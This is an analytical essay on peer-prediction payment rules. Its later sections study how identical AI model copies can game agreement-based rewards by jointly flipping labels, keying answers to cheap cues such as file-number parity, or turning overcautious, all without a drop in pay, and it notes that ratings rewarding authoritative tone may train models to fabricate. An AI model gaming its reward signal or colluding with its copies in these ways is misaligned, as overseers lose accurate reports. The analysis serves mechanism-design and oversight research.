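The penalty term works against always answering "yes" because that answer is the same on every scan. A misconception leads to "yes" on some scans and "no" on others, depending on what they show, just as the truth does. Reporters can therefore earn as much by agreeing about ragged edges as by agreeing about malignancy.

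Two readers who always give the same answer earn 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of scans on which they say "yes". The formula doesn't include their accuracy. If the textbook's mistake covered 80% of the benign growths instead of 40%, the readers would say "yes" to 90% of scans and be right on only 60%. They would earn 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the same as two independent readers who are each right on 80%.

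### What it costs to be right

Suppose one of the textbook readers learns to tell harmless ragged edges from dangerous ones and now reads every scan correctly, while her peers still follow the textbook. She matches them on all the malignant scans and 60% of the benign ones, or 80% overall. On pairs of different scans, she matches them 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% of the time. She therefore earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, down from 0.42.

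The loss is larger when the shared mistakes go in both directions. A reader who is always right, paired with peers who all make the same mistakes on 20% of scans, earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, while those peers earn 0.50 from one another. If the payment is the mutual information between reports, she earns 0.278 bits and they earn 1 bit.

A perfect reader also earns 0.30 from peers of 80% accuracy whose errors are independent, so perfect accuracy pays the same whether or not the peers err together. A reader who stays at 80% accuracy earns 0.18 if errors are independent and up to 0.50 if they are shared. If the readers share a fraction r of their draws, as in the earlier example, they earn 0.18 + 0.32r from one another. When r is above 0.375, this exceeds 0.30, and a reader who becomes perfectly accurate earns less than before.

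The textbook readers would all gain if enough of them corrected their mistake together, but none gains by going first. Each earns 0.42 now and would earn 0.50 if they all corrected it. If a fraction g of a reader's peers have done so, she earns 0.30 + 0.20g by correcting hers and 0.42 − 0.12g by keeping it, so correcting pays only when g is above three eighths. When the shared mistakes go in both directions, the readers have no common interest in accuracy, since they earn 0.50 either way.

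This doesn't contradict the theorem that honest reporting pays best. The theorem compares ways of reporting the same signal, and it doesn't imply that a better signal earns more than a worse one. A reader who has only her accurate signal can't earn more than the 0.30 she gets by reporting it.

But someone who has learned that the textbook is wrong usually remembers what it says, so for each scan she can write down the book's answer instead of her own and get her 0.42 back. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) illustrate this in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* with the question of which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, and experts know that it is Maine. An expert who also knows what most people think may well give the payer the wrong answer, Florida. If nine people in ten guess Florida, output agreement pays her 0.90 for repeating the mistake and at most 0.10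 for the right answer.

### Reporters who choose what to share

Non-experts can also have more than one thing to report. A student grading an essay can read it closely or just glance at its length, formatting and grammar. Those surface features are cheap signals, which take little effort to observe and which reporters can use to match one another. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) built a model around such signals in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

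In the model, each reporter can observe two signals about an object. The careful signal depends on the object's quality and takes effort to obtain. The easy signal takes no effort, and in the simplest version of the model it is unrelated to quality and identical for everybody. The payer wants the careful signal but sees only reports. "Truthful reporting" here means making the effort and then reporting the careful signal.

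The payer uses a universal rule, one he can run with three or more reporters and without knowing how the careful signals are distributed. Gao and colleagues count output agreement and correlated agreement as universal, but not the method of Miller and his co-authors, which needs that knowledge. One equilibrium Pareto dominates another if nobody earns less in it and somebody earns more. Correlated agreement was attractive because no other equilibrium under it pays more than truthful reporting. By Gao and colleagues' Theorem 1, no universal rule can guarantee that truthful reporting Pareto dominates once reporters have a second signal to use.

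To prove it, consider every distribution of signals for which honest reporting is an equilibrium under the rule, and look at what the reporters earn in each. There are two possibilities:

1. For some pair of distributions, F and G, reporters earn at least as much under F as under G, and somebody earns more. Now imagine a task where the careful signal is distributed according to G and the cheap one according to F. The payer can't see which signal the reports came from, so reporters who all use the cheap signal earn what F pays. Their equilibrium Pareto dominates truthful reporting.
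2. No such pair exists. Then truthful reporting can't Pareto dominate an equilibrium based on the cheap signal, whatever distributions the two signals have.

Theorem 2 also accounts for effort and gives the stronger result that, for every universal rule, there is a situation in which truthful reporting is itself Pareto dominated. In the proof, both signals have the same distribution, so reporters receive the same payments whichever signal they all use. The careful signal takes more effort, so every reporter would be better off if they all used the other one.

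In the scan example, suppose half of the films look dark, darkness has nothing to do with cancer, and each reader who glances at a film independently judges its darkness correctly 80% of the time. Two readers who glance produce the same table of joint reports as two careful ones, so any payment rule based only on the reports pays both pairs the same, although only the careful pair has done any work. Even a payer who knew exactly how honest reports are distributed would find nothing wrong with the glancing pair's reports.

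The theorems show that bad situations exist, but not how common they are. The proofs also assume that a reporter who has both signals will keep using the low-effort one if everyone else does. She will if the careful signal doesn't help her predict the others' reports, as when the low-effort signal is a cue unrelated to quality.

Such a cue is easy to find. Gao and colleagues point out that whenever reporters can see a description of the object, they could use a hash of it. A hash is a fixed recipe that turns a text into a number that looks random, and everybody who applies it to the same text gets the same number. (An object's name might do just as well, they say.) Suppose readers agree to write "yes" if the hash of the patient's file is even and "no" if it is odd. Before any cost of reading, correlated agreement pays a reader:

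| | Peer reads the scan | Peer follows the hash |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the scan | 0.18 | 0 |
| She follows the hash | 0 | 0.50 |

A careful reader's reports are uncorrelated with a hash user's, so neither earns anything from the other. Truthful reporting is therefore still an equilibrium as long as reading costs less than 0.18, because a reader whose peers are all honest would lose money by switching to the hash. But the equilibrium where everyone follows the hash pays almost three times as much, and a reader who expects more than 26% of her peers to follow it earns more by doing the same, even if reading costs her nothing.

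No pair of yes/no reporters can earn more than 0.50. When one answer is rare, two reporters who follow the hash earn more than two who read every scan correctly. If one scan in ten is malignant, the perfect readers earn 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while the hash users still earn 0.50. With five possible grades and a hash that makes them equally common, the pay for following the hash rises to 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

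Reporters don't need to read a cue perfectly to profit from it. If the cue is present half the time and each reporter reads it correctly with probability p, independently of the others, two cue users earn 2(p − 0.5)². Careful reading has p = 0.80 in this example, so reporters earn more from any cue they read more accurately than that, even before accounting for effort. Surface features are usually easier to detect than quality.

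Kong and Schoenebeck give numbers for a made-up class of students who grade essays as good or bad. Half the essays have good content, and half have good writing. The two go together in 80% of essays. A student who judges the content gets it right 70% of the time, and one who judges the writing gets that right 90% of the time. Length is a matter of counting, so everybody gets it right, but it is unrelated to content. Working out what these numbers imply for correlated agreement, and for a payer who takes the majority view of ten students, gives:

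| What students judge | One student agrees with the content | Majority of ten agrees with the content | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 70% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Writing | 74% | 80% | 0.32 |
| Length | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Students who judge the writing are paid more, even though their ten grades together are a less useful guide to the content than ten grades from students who judge the content directly. A single student who judges the writing is slightly more accurate about the content than one who judges it directly. But a badly written essay with good content misleads nearly all the students who judge writing, so adding more of them doesn't raise accuracy above 80%. Students who judge the content make separate mistakes, which mostly cancel out when their grades are combined.

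*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), which compares payment rules by how well they motivate effort, says that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's argument relies on a key assumption that all reporters have the same cue. In the paper's own simulations, reporters who make no effort give independent random answers, and correlated agreement then motivates a moderate amount of effort nearly as well as checking half of the tasks against the truth. The paper still accepts that the argument could be very strong, because many real tasks do have signals that reporters can get with little effort.

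Others doubt that a large group could settle on one cue. In a later version of their paper, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concede that a big class probably couldn't agree on one feature of an essay. They reply that students who each combined several features, such as length, references, spelling and vocabulary, would arrive at similar grades anyway. This version also allows the low-effort signal to be somewhat related to quality, which describes grammar in essays better than a hash does.

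### When the payer wants what people share

Many payers want reporters' impressions rather than a correct answer. Shnayder and colleagues list tasks such as reporting whether a restaurant was noisy or what emotions a video aroused. If most diners found the restaurant noisy, it was noisy in the sense that matters to the next diner, and it makes little sense to call their agreement an error. Paying reporters for what they have in common seems right for such tasks.

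This is correct when the shared reaction is both what the payer wants and the easiest thing to agree on, as when a studio asks whether a trailer is funny. Otherwise, reporters can again be paid for agreeing on signals that take little effort to get. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown mention people who review a restaurant for its decor without eating there, or a film based on its trailer. Two reviewers may agree more about the decor than about the food, and a payer who wanted to know about the food will then pay them more for reporting on the decor.

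People who rate AI models' answers are in a similar position. Their ratings look like preferences, and developers use them to train the models. But *Spot Check Equivalence* notes that it is much easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds than whether it is true. Training on labels that reward an authoritative tone may encourage models to make things up.

When tastes differ, the payment also pushes the minority to hide theirs. Suppose that half of a city's restaurants are lively and half are quiet, that four diners in five like the lively ones and the fifth likes the quiet ones, and that all of them report honestly. A diner earns 0.50 from a peer who shares her taste and −0.50 from one with the opposite taste, so diners in the majority average 0.30 and diners in the minority average −0.30. A minority diner who knows that her taste is unusual can average 0.30 by reversing her reports.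 Shnayder and colleagues assume that the signals have the same joint distribution whoever the reporters are, and that assumption fails badly here. A payer can therefore use agreement to learn what most people like, but he will learn little about what the rest like.

### Whether people find the better-paid equilibrium

Real people might also tell the truth even when a rule has several equilibria. Miller and his co-authors expected this, arguing that reporters can't easily communicate and that many of them prefer to be honest. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested it in *Trick or Treat* with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

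The workers played children trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. At an A house, 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, and at a B house 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks everyone what they got and pays them according to a table that compares their answers. The instructions said that players could claim either candy. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds without talking, but could see a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. Each player received a dollar plus the average of her payments, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50 a round.

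The researchers tested four payment tables, each with an honest equilibrium. In a fifth condition, each player sat alone and received $0.90 a round whatever she said. The researchers inferred players' strategies with a statistical model, and a simpler count of matching actions gave almost identical results.

| Payment table | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | What happened |
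|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| 2. Either match pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games settled on everyone claiming gummy bears |
| 3. All giving the same answer is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| 4. All giving the same answer pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
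| 5. Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

With the first two tables, players settled on honesty in at most about one game in twenty. The second table paid the same for matching on either candy, but gummy bears were more likely, at 55%, and many players wrote in the exit survey that they had coordinated on gummy bears for that reason. With the first table, players earned an average of $1.13, compared with the $0.91 that honesty would have paid.

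The third and fourth tables are less clear evidence of strategic skill. The third had a better-paid uninformative equilibrium in which three players claim one candy and earn $1.50 each, while the fourth claims the other and earns $0.90. Players reached it in fewer than 5% of games. More than half of all players made nearly random claims. Under the fourth table, honesty paid much more than everyone giving the same answer. This stopped the players from all agreeing but did not make them honest.

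So people do find better-paid equilibria that are easy to see, but often miss complicated ones. This suggests that strangers are likely to settle on the grammar of an essay but not on a hash of a patient's file. The experiment contained no such cue, because each player drew her own candy. It also didn't use correlated agreement, under which giving the same answer every time earns nothing.

The setting of Gao, Mao and colleagues' experiment was also unfavorable to honesty in some ways. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, observe that the players saw only the payments and that nobody told them honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have reason to. The players also kept the same partners throughout, which made it easier to learn to cooperate. In another way the setting favored honesty,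 because looking at a candy takes no effort. Gao, Mao and colleagues say that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic play, which they didn't test. But those are also the tasks where reporters are most tempted to rely on a signal that takes little effort to get.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown count three experiments in which people did report truthfully. In one, psychologists answering an anonymous survey admitted to more questionable research practices when the researchers used a related payment method. Shnayder and colleagues note that another of the three offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate on one, and they still find the evidence that people pick the better-paid equilibrium compelling. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also describes an attempt to test peer prediction on long-term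 forecasts, which was inconclusive because every group's average error was worse than that of random guessing.

Small individual gains can lead reporters to a better-paid equilibrium even if they aren't looking for one. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how this happens under output agreement when people perceive more than they can report. Suppose that graders form an impression of an essay on a continuous scale where the average is 0, and that the teacher tells them to write "high" above 0.1 and "low" below it. Their impressions are partly shared and partly individual. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should write "high", but she puts the chance that her peer's impression is also above 0.1 at only 48%, so she expects "low" to pay better. If the graders closest to the line switch, the effective line moves up to, say, 0.13. The next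 few then have a reason to switch, and this continues until everybody writes "low" on every essay.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's version of correlated agreement, in many cases the graders' threshold moves to a stable position, though the teacher can't choose where it is, and the equilibria where everyone gives one answer are unstable. This makes the subtracted term more valuable than the theory of yes/no signals suggests. But Frongillo, Kash and Monroe leave aside graders who respond to something like the first word of an essay, and the subtracted term doesn't protect against that.

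The essay class of Kong and Schoenebeck shows the same gradual shift toward a signal that is easier to judge. If all the students judge content, each earns 0.08. A student who switches to judging the writing matches the content's quality 74% of the time instead of 70%, so she agrees with her peers slightly more often and earns 0.096. She gains even if no one else switches and judging content takes no extra effort, and each student who follows her makes judging the writing more profitable. If students judged content with more than 74% accuracy, the first to switch wouldn't gain unless switching saved her enough effort. With the numbers as they are, the whole class ends up judging the writing, and each student earns 0.32. They wouldn't go on to judge length, because the first student to try it would earn nothing, even though each would earn 0.50 if they all switched together.

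## Identical copies: why truthful reporting only ties with relabelings

The students who judged one another's writing could all have earned more by judging length instead, but only if they had switched together. Separate people find this hard to arrange, but copies of one reporter always switch together.

Suppose the company with the scans sends them to ten hospitals that all use the same AI model with the same settings. Given the same scan, the ten copies reach the same conclusion, right or wrong. This is the case r = 1 in the example of shared draws, where the signal is "yes" on half of the scans and right on 80% of them. Each copy turns its signal into a report by following a policy. The policy is a strategy built into the model, so all ten copies have the same one.

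### One copy changing, or all of them

The definition of equilibrium concerns one reporter who changes her strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. By that standard, honesty among copies looks very secure. Suppose one hospital's copy starts swapping "yes" and "no" in its reports. Its earnings fall from 1 to 0 under output agreement and from 0.50 to −0.50 under correlated agreement. Under the original method with the logarithmic rule, a payer who knows that copies always agree treats a "no" as a prediction that the peer will certainly say "no". The peer says "yes" instead, so the copy's score is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

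Mutual information is the exception, because if one copy says "no" exactly when the other says "yes", each list of reports still predicts the other perfectly and both copies earn the full bit. Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem guarantees only that a lone misreport lowers the reporter's payment when it isn't a one-to-one relabeling. If one copy instead changed a random quarter of its "no" answers to "yes", its payment would drop from 1 bit to 0.55.

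The picture changes when all the copies make the same change:

| Rule | All honest | One copy flips | All flip | One copy always says "yes" | All always say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Original method, logarithmic rule | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

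Identical copies can change their reports together without planning to. If the model learned from records in which a 1 meant "benign", and the company's form uses a 1 for "malignant", all ten copies flip their answers from the first scan onward. If a developer adjusts the model so that it earns more, every hospital gets the adjusted model. Kong and colleagues describe work by Jurca and Faltings on groups of reporters who choose a plan before seeing their signals and on groups who talk after seeing them. Copies don't need to do either, because they follow the same policy and receive the same signal.

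Shnayder and colleagues set relabelings aside as a practical concern because they "require coordination and provide no benefit over being truthful". Kong and Schoenebeck add that relabelings seem unnatural and risky, and take as much effort as honesty. These reasons hold for people. A student who swaps "good" and "bad" alone loses money under correlated agreement, so she would have to trust the rest of the class to swap too. Copies need no coordination and face no such risk, but relabeling still pays them no more than the truth. The payment therefore gives copies no reason to start relabeling, or to stop if their labels are already reversed.

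### What a shared policy earns under each rule

Let f be any fixed function from signals to reports. When two identical copies both report f(X), they match on every task, so under output agreement each earns 1, the most the rule can pay. With two possible answers, the four such functions are reporting the signal, reporting its opposite, always saying "yes" and always saying "no". With five grades there are 5⁵ = 3,125 functions, of which 120 are one-to-one, and honest grading earns the same as every other function. Independent readers earned 0.68 by reporting honestly and 1 by always saying "yes". Honest copies earn as much as copies that always say "yes", but so do copies that use any other fixed function. Output agreement can elicit at most common knowledge, and the copies' signal is common knowledge among them, but they earn nothing extra by reporting it.

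The original method gives the same result for a different reason. When a reporter reports f(X), the payer predicts with probability 1 that the peer will also report f(X). This prediction is always correct, so the logarithmic rule always pays ln 1 = 0, its maximum.

No payment table for a single task can make truthful reporting strictly the best strategy for identical copies. The copies all say "yes" or all say "no". Suppose the rule pays each copy u for a unanimous "yes" and v for a unanimous "no". Honest copies earn u on some tasks and v on others, so their average lies between u and v. Copies that always give the better-paid answer earn at least as much. This holds for any number of copies and any rule that depends only on the reports.

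Kong and colleagues do have a rule that makes truthful reporting the best-paid equilibrium when reporters have noisy yes/no signals about a single task. They choose the scoring rule so that truthful reporting pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals. Then they subtract a penalty from a reporter's payment whenever all the others give the same answer. Her own report doesn't affect the penalty, so her incentives don't change, but members of a group that always says "yes" are penalized every time.

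The penalty works only if honest reporters are rarely unanimous, which requires a large enough group. In an example where the chance of a "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, Kong and colleagues find that 30 reporters are enough. No number of identical copies is enough, because honest copies are always unanimous and incur the penalty on every task.

Asking the copies for more than an answer doesn't break the tie either. In the Bayesian truth serum, a method of Prelec's that Kong and Schoenebeck analyze, each reporter gives an answer and also predicts how everybody else's answers will be divided. The payment for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the share a peer predicted, so an answer earns money if it is more common than predicted. A copy can predict the others' answers exactly because they are the same as its own, so the actual and predicted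 shares are both 100%. The logarithm of their ratio is zero, so the honest policy, the flip and the constant answers all earn nothing.

Rules that compare answers across tasks do better, because they don't pay for constants. Under correlated agreement, copies that follow f always match on the same task, and on different tasks they match as often as chance allows. Each earns

1 − (sum over all answers of the squared share of tasks that get that answer).

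Relabeling the answers doesn't change the sum of their squared shares, so it pays the same as truthful reporting. Merging two answers increases the sum and reduces the payment. If five grades are equally common, honest copies earn 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.80, while copies that write "one" whenever they think one or two earn 1 − (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.72.

In this respect, it is easier to design payments for copies than for noisy reporters. Noisy students could raise their pay by merging neighboring grades when only exact matches counted, and a labeler could call every ape a monkey without losing pay. Copies never give different answers to the same task, so Δ is positive for matching answers and negative for all others. Under this condition, Shnayder and colleagues prove that paying for exact matches is strongly truthful, so only relabelings pay as much as truthful reporting.

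Payment by mutual information leads to the same ties. The information that a variable gives about itself is its entropy, the uncertainty that learning it removes, so copies that follow f earn

I(f(X);f(X)) = H(f(X)) = −(sum over all answers of share × log₂ share).

Relabeling the answers leaves the payment unchanged, but merging answers lowers it because the reports no longer distinguish them. With the five grades, honest copies earn log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and copies that merge "one" and "two" earn 1.92. This argument is needed because copies don't meet the condition that Kong and Schoenebeck use to prove that mergers reduce the payment. The condition requires P(x1, x2) / (P(x1) P(x2)) to be different for every pair of signals, but for copies the ratio is zero for every pair that disagrees.

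Under mutual information, truthful reporting ties with relabelings at every level of noise, not only when the reports are identical copies. The formula adds up one term for each pair of signals, and renaming the signals only changes the order of the terms. The two independent readers with 80% accuracy earn 0.096 bits if they are honest, and the same if one or both of them swap "yes" and "no".

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that such ties are unavoidable by comparing two worlds. In world A, 70% of growths look malignant. World B is the same except that "malignant" and "benign" are swapped, so 30% look malignant. Honest reporters in B produce the same reports as flippers in A, and flippers in B produce the same reports as honest reporters in A. A payer who doesn't know which world he is in must therefore pay the two groups in each pair the same. If a rule paid honest reporters more than flippers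 in both worlds, honest reporters in A would earn more than flippers in A, and so more than honest reporters in B. By the same reasoning, honest reporters in B would earn more than honest reporters in A. These can't both be true, so no rule can always pay honesty more than flipping.

### What noise contributed

The proof applies to payers who know nothing about the signals beforehand. The payer in the original method knows how likely each pair of signals is. If his reporters are noisy, he can use this knowledge to pay them more for the truth than for flipped reports. This advantage shrinks as the reporters become more alike.

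Suppose all the reporters apply the same relabeling f. A reporter who sees x1 reports f(x1), and the payer uses his table to predict the peer's signal as if f(x1) were what she had seen. The peer reports f(x2). Under the logarithmic rule, the truth then earns more than the relabeling by

sum over all pairs of P(x1, x2) × ln [ P(X2 = x2 | X1 = x1) / P(X2 = f(x2) | X1 = f(x1)) ].

This is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. Each divergence is the average score a forecaster loses by stating one set of probabilities when another is correct. It is never negative, so truthful reporting never earns less than a relabeling, and the two tie only when the payer's table of predictions is unchanged by the relabeling. The rule uses natural logarithms, so the divergences are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

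Suppose that when one reporter sees "yes", the other does too with probability 0.90, and when one sees "no", the other does too with probability 0.70. The two kinds of disagreement must be equally common, so three signals in four are "yes". If both reporters flip their signals, a reporter who sees "yes" reports "no", and the payer predicts a "no" from the peer with probability 0.70. The peer actually reports "no" 90% of the time, and this mismatch lowers the average score by 0.116 nats. A reporter who sees "no" reports "yes", and the payer predicts a "yes" from the peer with probability 0.90, although the peer reports "yes" only 70% of the time. This lowers the average score by 0.154 nats. Because "yes" signals are three times as common as "no" signals, the overall average loss is 0.126 nats.

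If the reporters' signals become more alike, but "yes" remains three times as common, the payments are:

| Agreement on "yes" | Agreement on "no" | All honest | All flip | Lead of the truth | All always say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.3965 | −0.5222 | 0.1257 | −0.1054 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.0757 | −0.0859 | 0.0102 | −0.0101 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the reporters agree more often, truthful reporting pays more, but its advantage over flipping shrinks to zero. Copies that disagreed on only one or two tasks in a hundred would lose about a hundredth of a nat per task by flipping.

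With noisy reporters, a joint flip may not be an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that satisfies each customer with a fixed probability, equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. A satisfied customer expects the next one to be satisfied with probability 0.62, and an unsatisfied customer with probability 0.57. Under their scoring rule, a customer should report "satisfied" only if she thinks her peer will do so with a probability above 0.594. If everybody else flips, an unsatisfied customer expects only 43% of the others to say "satisfied". She does better by saying "unsatisfied", so the flip is not an equilibrium. With identical copies it always is, because a copy that sees "unsatisfied" when all the others flip can be sure that its peers will say "satisfied", and it earns most by saying the same.

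In the table's last row, a payer can know something useful that his rule doesn't use. Three signals in four are "yes" in every row, so a payer who looked at the flipped reports would notice that only one in four is "yes". The original method scores only the prediction of the peer's answer given the reporter's, and that prediction is correct whether or not the reports are flipped.

The version of the original method that pays honest reporters the mutual information of their signals does use the base rate, because it subtracts the score of a prediction made without any report. The score before subtraction is always zero for copies, so they are paid −ln q, where q is the payer's prior probability of the answer they gave. When three signals in four are "yes", honest copies earn 0.56 nats on average, copies that flip earn 1.11, and copies that always say "no" earn 1.39. Copies therefore earn the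 most by always giving the rarest answer, even though the subtraction is meant to stop reporters from being paid for uninformative reports. A lone copy that tried this would still lose, because the subtracted amount depends only on its peer's report.

### Any accuracy fits the reports

The ties matter because the payer can't make up for them by studying the reports. Suppose ten copies read 1,000 scans and report "yes" for the same 500. If those 500 growths are the malignant ones, the copies are always right, and if the other 500 are, the copies are always wrong. If 400 of the malignant growths are among the 500 that got a "yes" and 100 are not, the copies are right 80% of the time. The ten lists are the same in all of these cases and every case in between, and more copies would only add more identical lists.

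When errors are independent, the match rate leaves far fewer possible accuracies. If two readers have the same accuracy on both kinds of scan and match on 68% of the scans, each must be right on either 80% or 20% of them. Assuming that they do better than guessing leaves only 80%. For copies, any accuracy from 0 to 100% remains possible, and the same assumption rules out only the lower half of that range.

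Knowing how common the right answers are narrows the range of possible accuracy somewhat. If three growths in four are malignant and the copies say "yes" to three in four, they must be right at least half the time. In the worst case, every benign growth gets a "yes", and the other "yes" answers, covering 50% of the scans, are correct. If both rates are nine in ten, the lowest possible accuracy is 80%. But that is weak evidence of skill, since saying "yes" to every scan would be right 90% of the time.

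Copies of a language model often give different answers to the same question, because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model has a preferred answer for each scan, which is right 80% of the time, and each copy gives that answer 95% of the time, independently of the others. Two copies then match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the scans. A payer who assumed their errors were independent would conclude that each copy is 95% accurate, but each is right on only 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the scans. The match rate depends on how often the copies depart from the preferred answer, not on how often that answer is wrong.

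### When the truth earns less than a tie

So far the copies' reports have depended only on their signals, and no policy of that kind earns more than truthful reporting under correlated agreement or mutual information. But copies also see the task, and their policy can use anything in it.

Suppose again that "no" is the right answer on 90% of the scans, and that the copies are always right. Like the perfect readers in the earlier example, they earn 0.18 under correlated agreement if they report honestly. They earn 0.50 if they instead base their reports on an easy-to-check signal that splits the scans evenly, such as whether the patient's file number is odd. Under mutual information, honest copies earn 0.47 bits, and copies using the even split earn 1 bit. People would have to agree on the signal first, but copies can coordinate without doing so if their shared policy already uses it.

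The copies can profit from this while still basing their answers on the scans. Suppose they become a little overcautious and also say "yes" to one benign growth in nine, choosing the ones that look most suspicious. They now say "yes" to 20% of the scans instead of 10%, and each earns 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 instead of 0.18, although their accuracy has fallen from 100% to 90%. If only one copy did this, it would match its honest peers on 90% of the scans and on 74% of pairs of different scans, so it would earn 0.16, less than the 0.18 it earns by reporting truthfully. If all the copies said "yes" to still more scans, their pay would keep rising until they said "yes" to half of them.

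This is consistent with information monotonicity, which applies to reporters who garble their signals independently. Copies that all call the same benign growths malignant garble their signals in the same way, and correlated agreement rewards their shared mistakes as if they were shared knowledge.

A cleverer comparison across tasks can't fix this either. The reasoning about u and v also applies to a whole batch of tasks if each completed answer sheet counts as a single answer. Honest copies hand in different sheets for different batches, and their average payment can't exceed the payment for the best-paid sheet. Copies that always handed in that sheet would therefore earn at least as much as honest ones under any payment rule. The payer can defeat a memorized sheet by shuffling the tasks, but copies can tie the same answers to features of the tasks instead. Gao and colleagues make the general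 point when they write, about uninformative equilibria, that reporters "can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy".

### Tests with a few known answers

A payer who fears that his copies have their labels reversed can check them against a few known answers. If he has biopsies for 11 scans and checks whether the copies got at least 6 right, he will tell honest copies with 80% accuracy from flipped ones about 99% of the time. The flip affects every scan, so he can use any scans for the test. More possible answers mean more relabelings to rule out. Five grades have 120, counting the truthful one, but a few known examples of each grade will still identify the right one.

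The same test is much weaker when the relabeling is confined to a topic. Suppose 2% of the scans come from an old type of machine that prints films with light and dark reversed, and the copies swap "yes" and "no" on those scans only. The copies still agree with each other on every scan. If half of the old machine's scans are malignant, like the rest, all four rules pay exactly the same as before. Even if the copies would have said "yes" to 90% of the old machine's scans without the flip, the flip would lower the payment under correlated agreement only from 0.50 to 0.4995.

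If the company picks 11 known answers at random, there is an 80% chance that none will be from the old machine. It would need 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one wrong answer proves little about copies that are wrong on one scan in five anyway. To get 11 from the old machine, it would need 550 on average.

The company could also track overall accuracy, but this falls only from 80% to 78.8%. The company would need about 4,400 known answers for a drop that small to be twice the sampling error. The test becomes practical only if somebody suspects the old machine and collects known answers specifically for its scans.

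If the copies can recognize ten topics, they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to flip their answers in some topics and not others. Only one of these, flipping none, is truthful, and if "yes" and "no" are equally common in every topic, all of them pay the same. Even if the payer knows a few answers in nine of the topics, he can't tell whether the copies flipped the tenth. As the topics become narrower, with fewer tasks in each, the reports come closer to being consistent with any level of accuracy, and the payer needs trusted reports about nearly everything.

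Checking how often each answer appears has similar limits. A payer who knows that three growths in four are malignant will notice if the copies flip every answer, but not if they say "yes" to the wrong three quarters of the scans.

### Tests that shuffle what each reporter sees

Instead of buying known answers, a payer can make it harder for reporters to coordinate. The theory of correlated agreement already assumes that each reporter gets the tasks in her own random order. Shnayder and colleagues prove that a reporter who changes her strategy from task to task then earns the same as one who always uses the average of her strategies. For example, if she says "yes" to her odd-numbered tasks, those tasks fall at random places in her peer's list, so her pattern is unrelated to his. The proof covers patterns based on task order, but two copies that change their policy for the old machine's scans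 will do so on the same scans, wherever these appear in their lists.

A payer can also shuffle the labels within a task. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies reporters who rank several items, such as conference papers or a language model's answers to a question. Each reporter earns 1 for every pair of items that she and her peer put in the same order and loses 1 for every pair they put in opposite orders. With three items, the score runs from −3 to 3. Chen and colleagues prove that if the others are honest, honesty is best for any reporter who prefers more money to less, even one who dislikes risk.

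But a group can ignore the items and all report "A, then B, then C", which earns the full 3 every time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues shuffle the labels separately for each reporter and, when a language model is answering, also rephrase the items. One reporter's A may then be another's C, so the fixed ranking earns zero on average. The remaining strategies depend on what reporters think of the items. Chen and colleagues prove that none of these pays more than truthful reporting and that only one pays the same, in which everybody ranks the items from worst to best.

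The proof assumes that the reporters' signals are independent once the true state of the items is known, and that every possible signal can occur in every true state. Identical copies break these assumptions, which allows more ties. For example, every copy could put its top-ranked item last and move the other two up. This strategy doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling them doesn't affect it, and the copies still produce identical rankings and earn 3. The same is true of all six ways of rearranging three places.

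Noisy reporters score lower when they rearrange their reports this way. Suppose one person ranks three items A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. If they report honestly, they differ on one pair of the three, and each scores 2 − 1 = 1. If they both move their favorite to last place, they report B, C, A and A, C, B. They then differ on all three pairs, and each scores −3. As with the original method, truthful reporting pays better than a rearrangement because honest reporters have small disagreements. Identical copies have no such disagreements, so for them the truth only ties.

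For the scans, the company could ask some copies "Is this malignant?" and others "Is this benign?", and convert the answers afterwards. Copies that say "yes" to every question would then contradict each other and earn 0.50 under output agreement instead of 1. Copies that give the opposite of their opinion would still agree with each other. If the model thinks a growth is malignant, a copy asked whether it is malignant says "no", a copy asked whether it is benign says "yes", and the company records "benign" from both.

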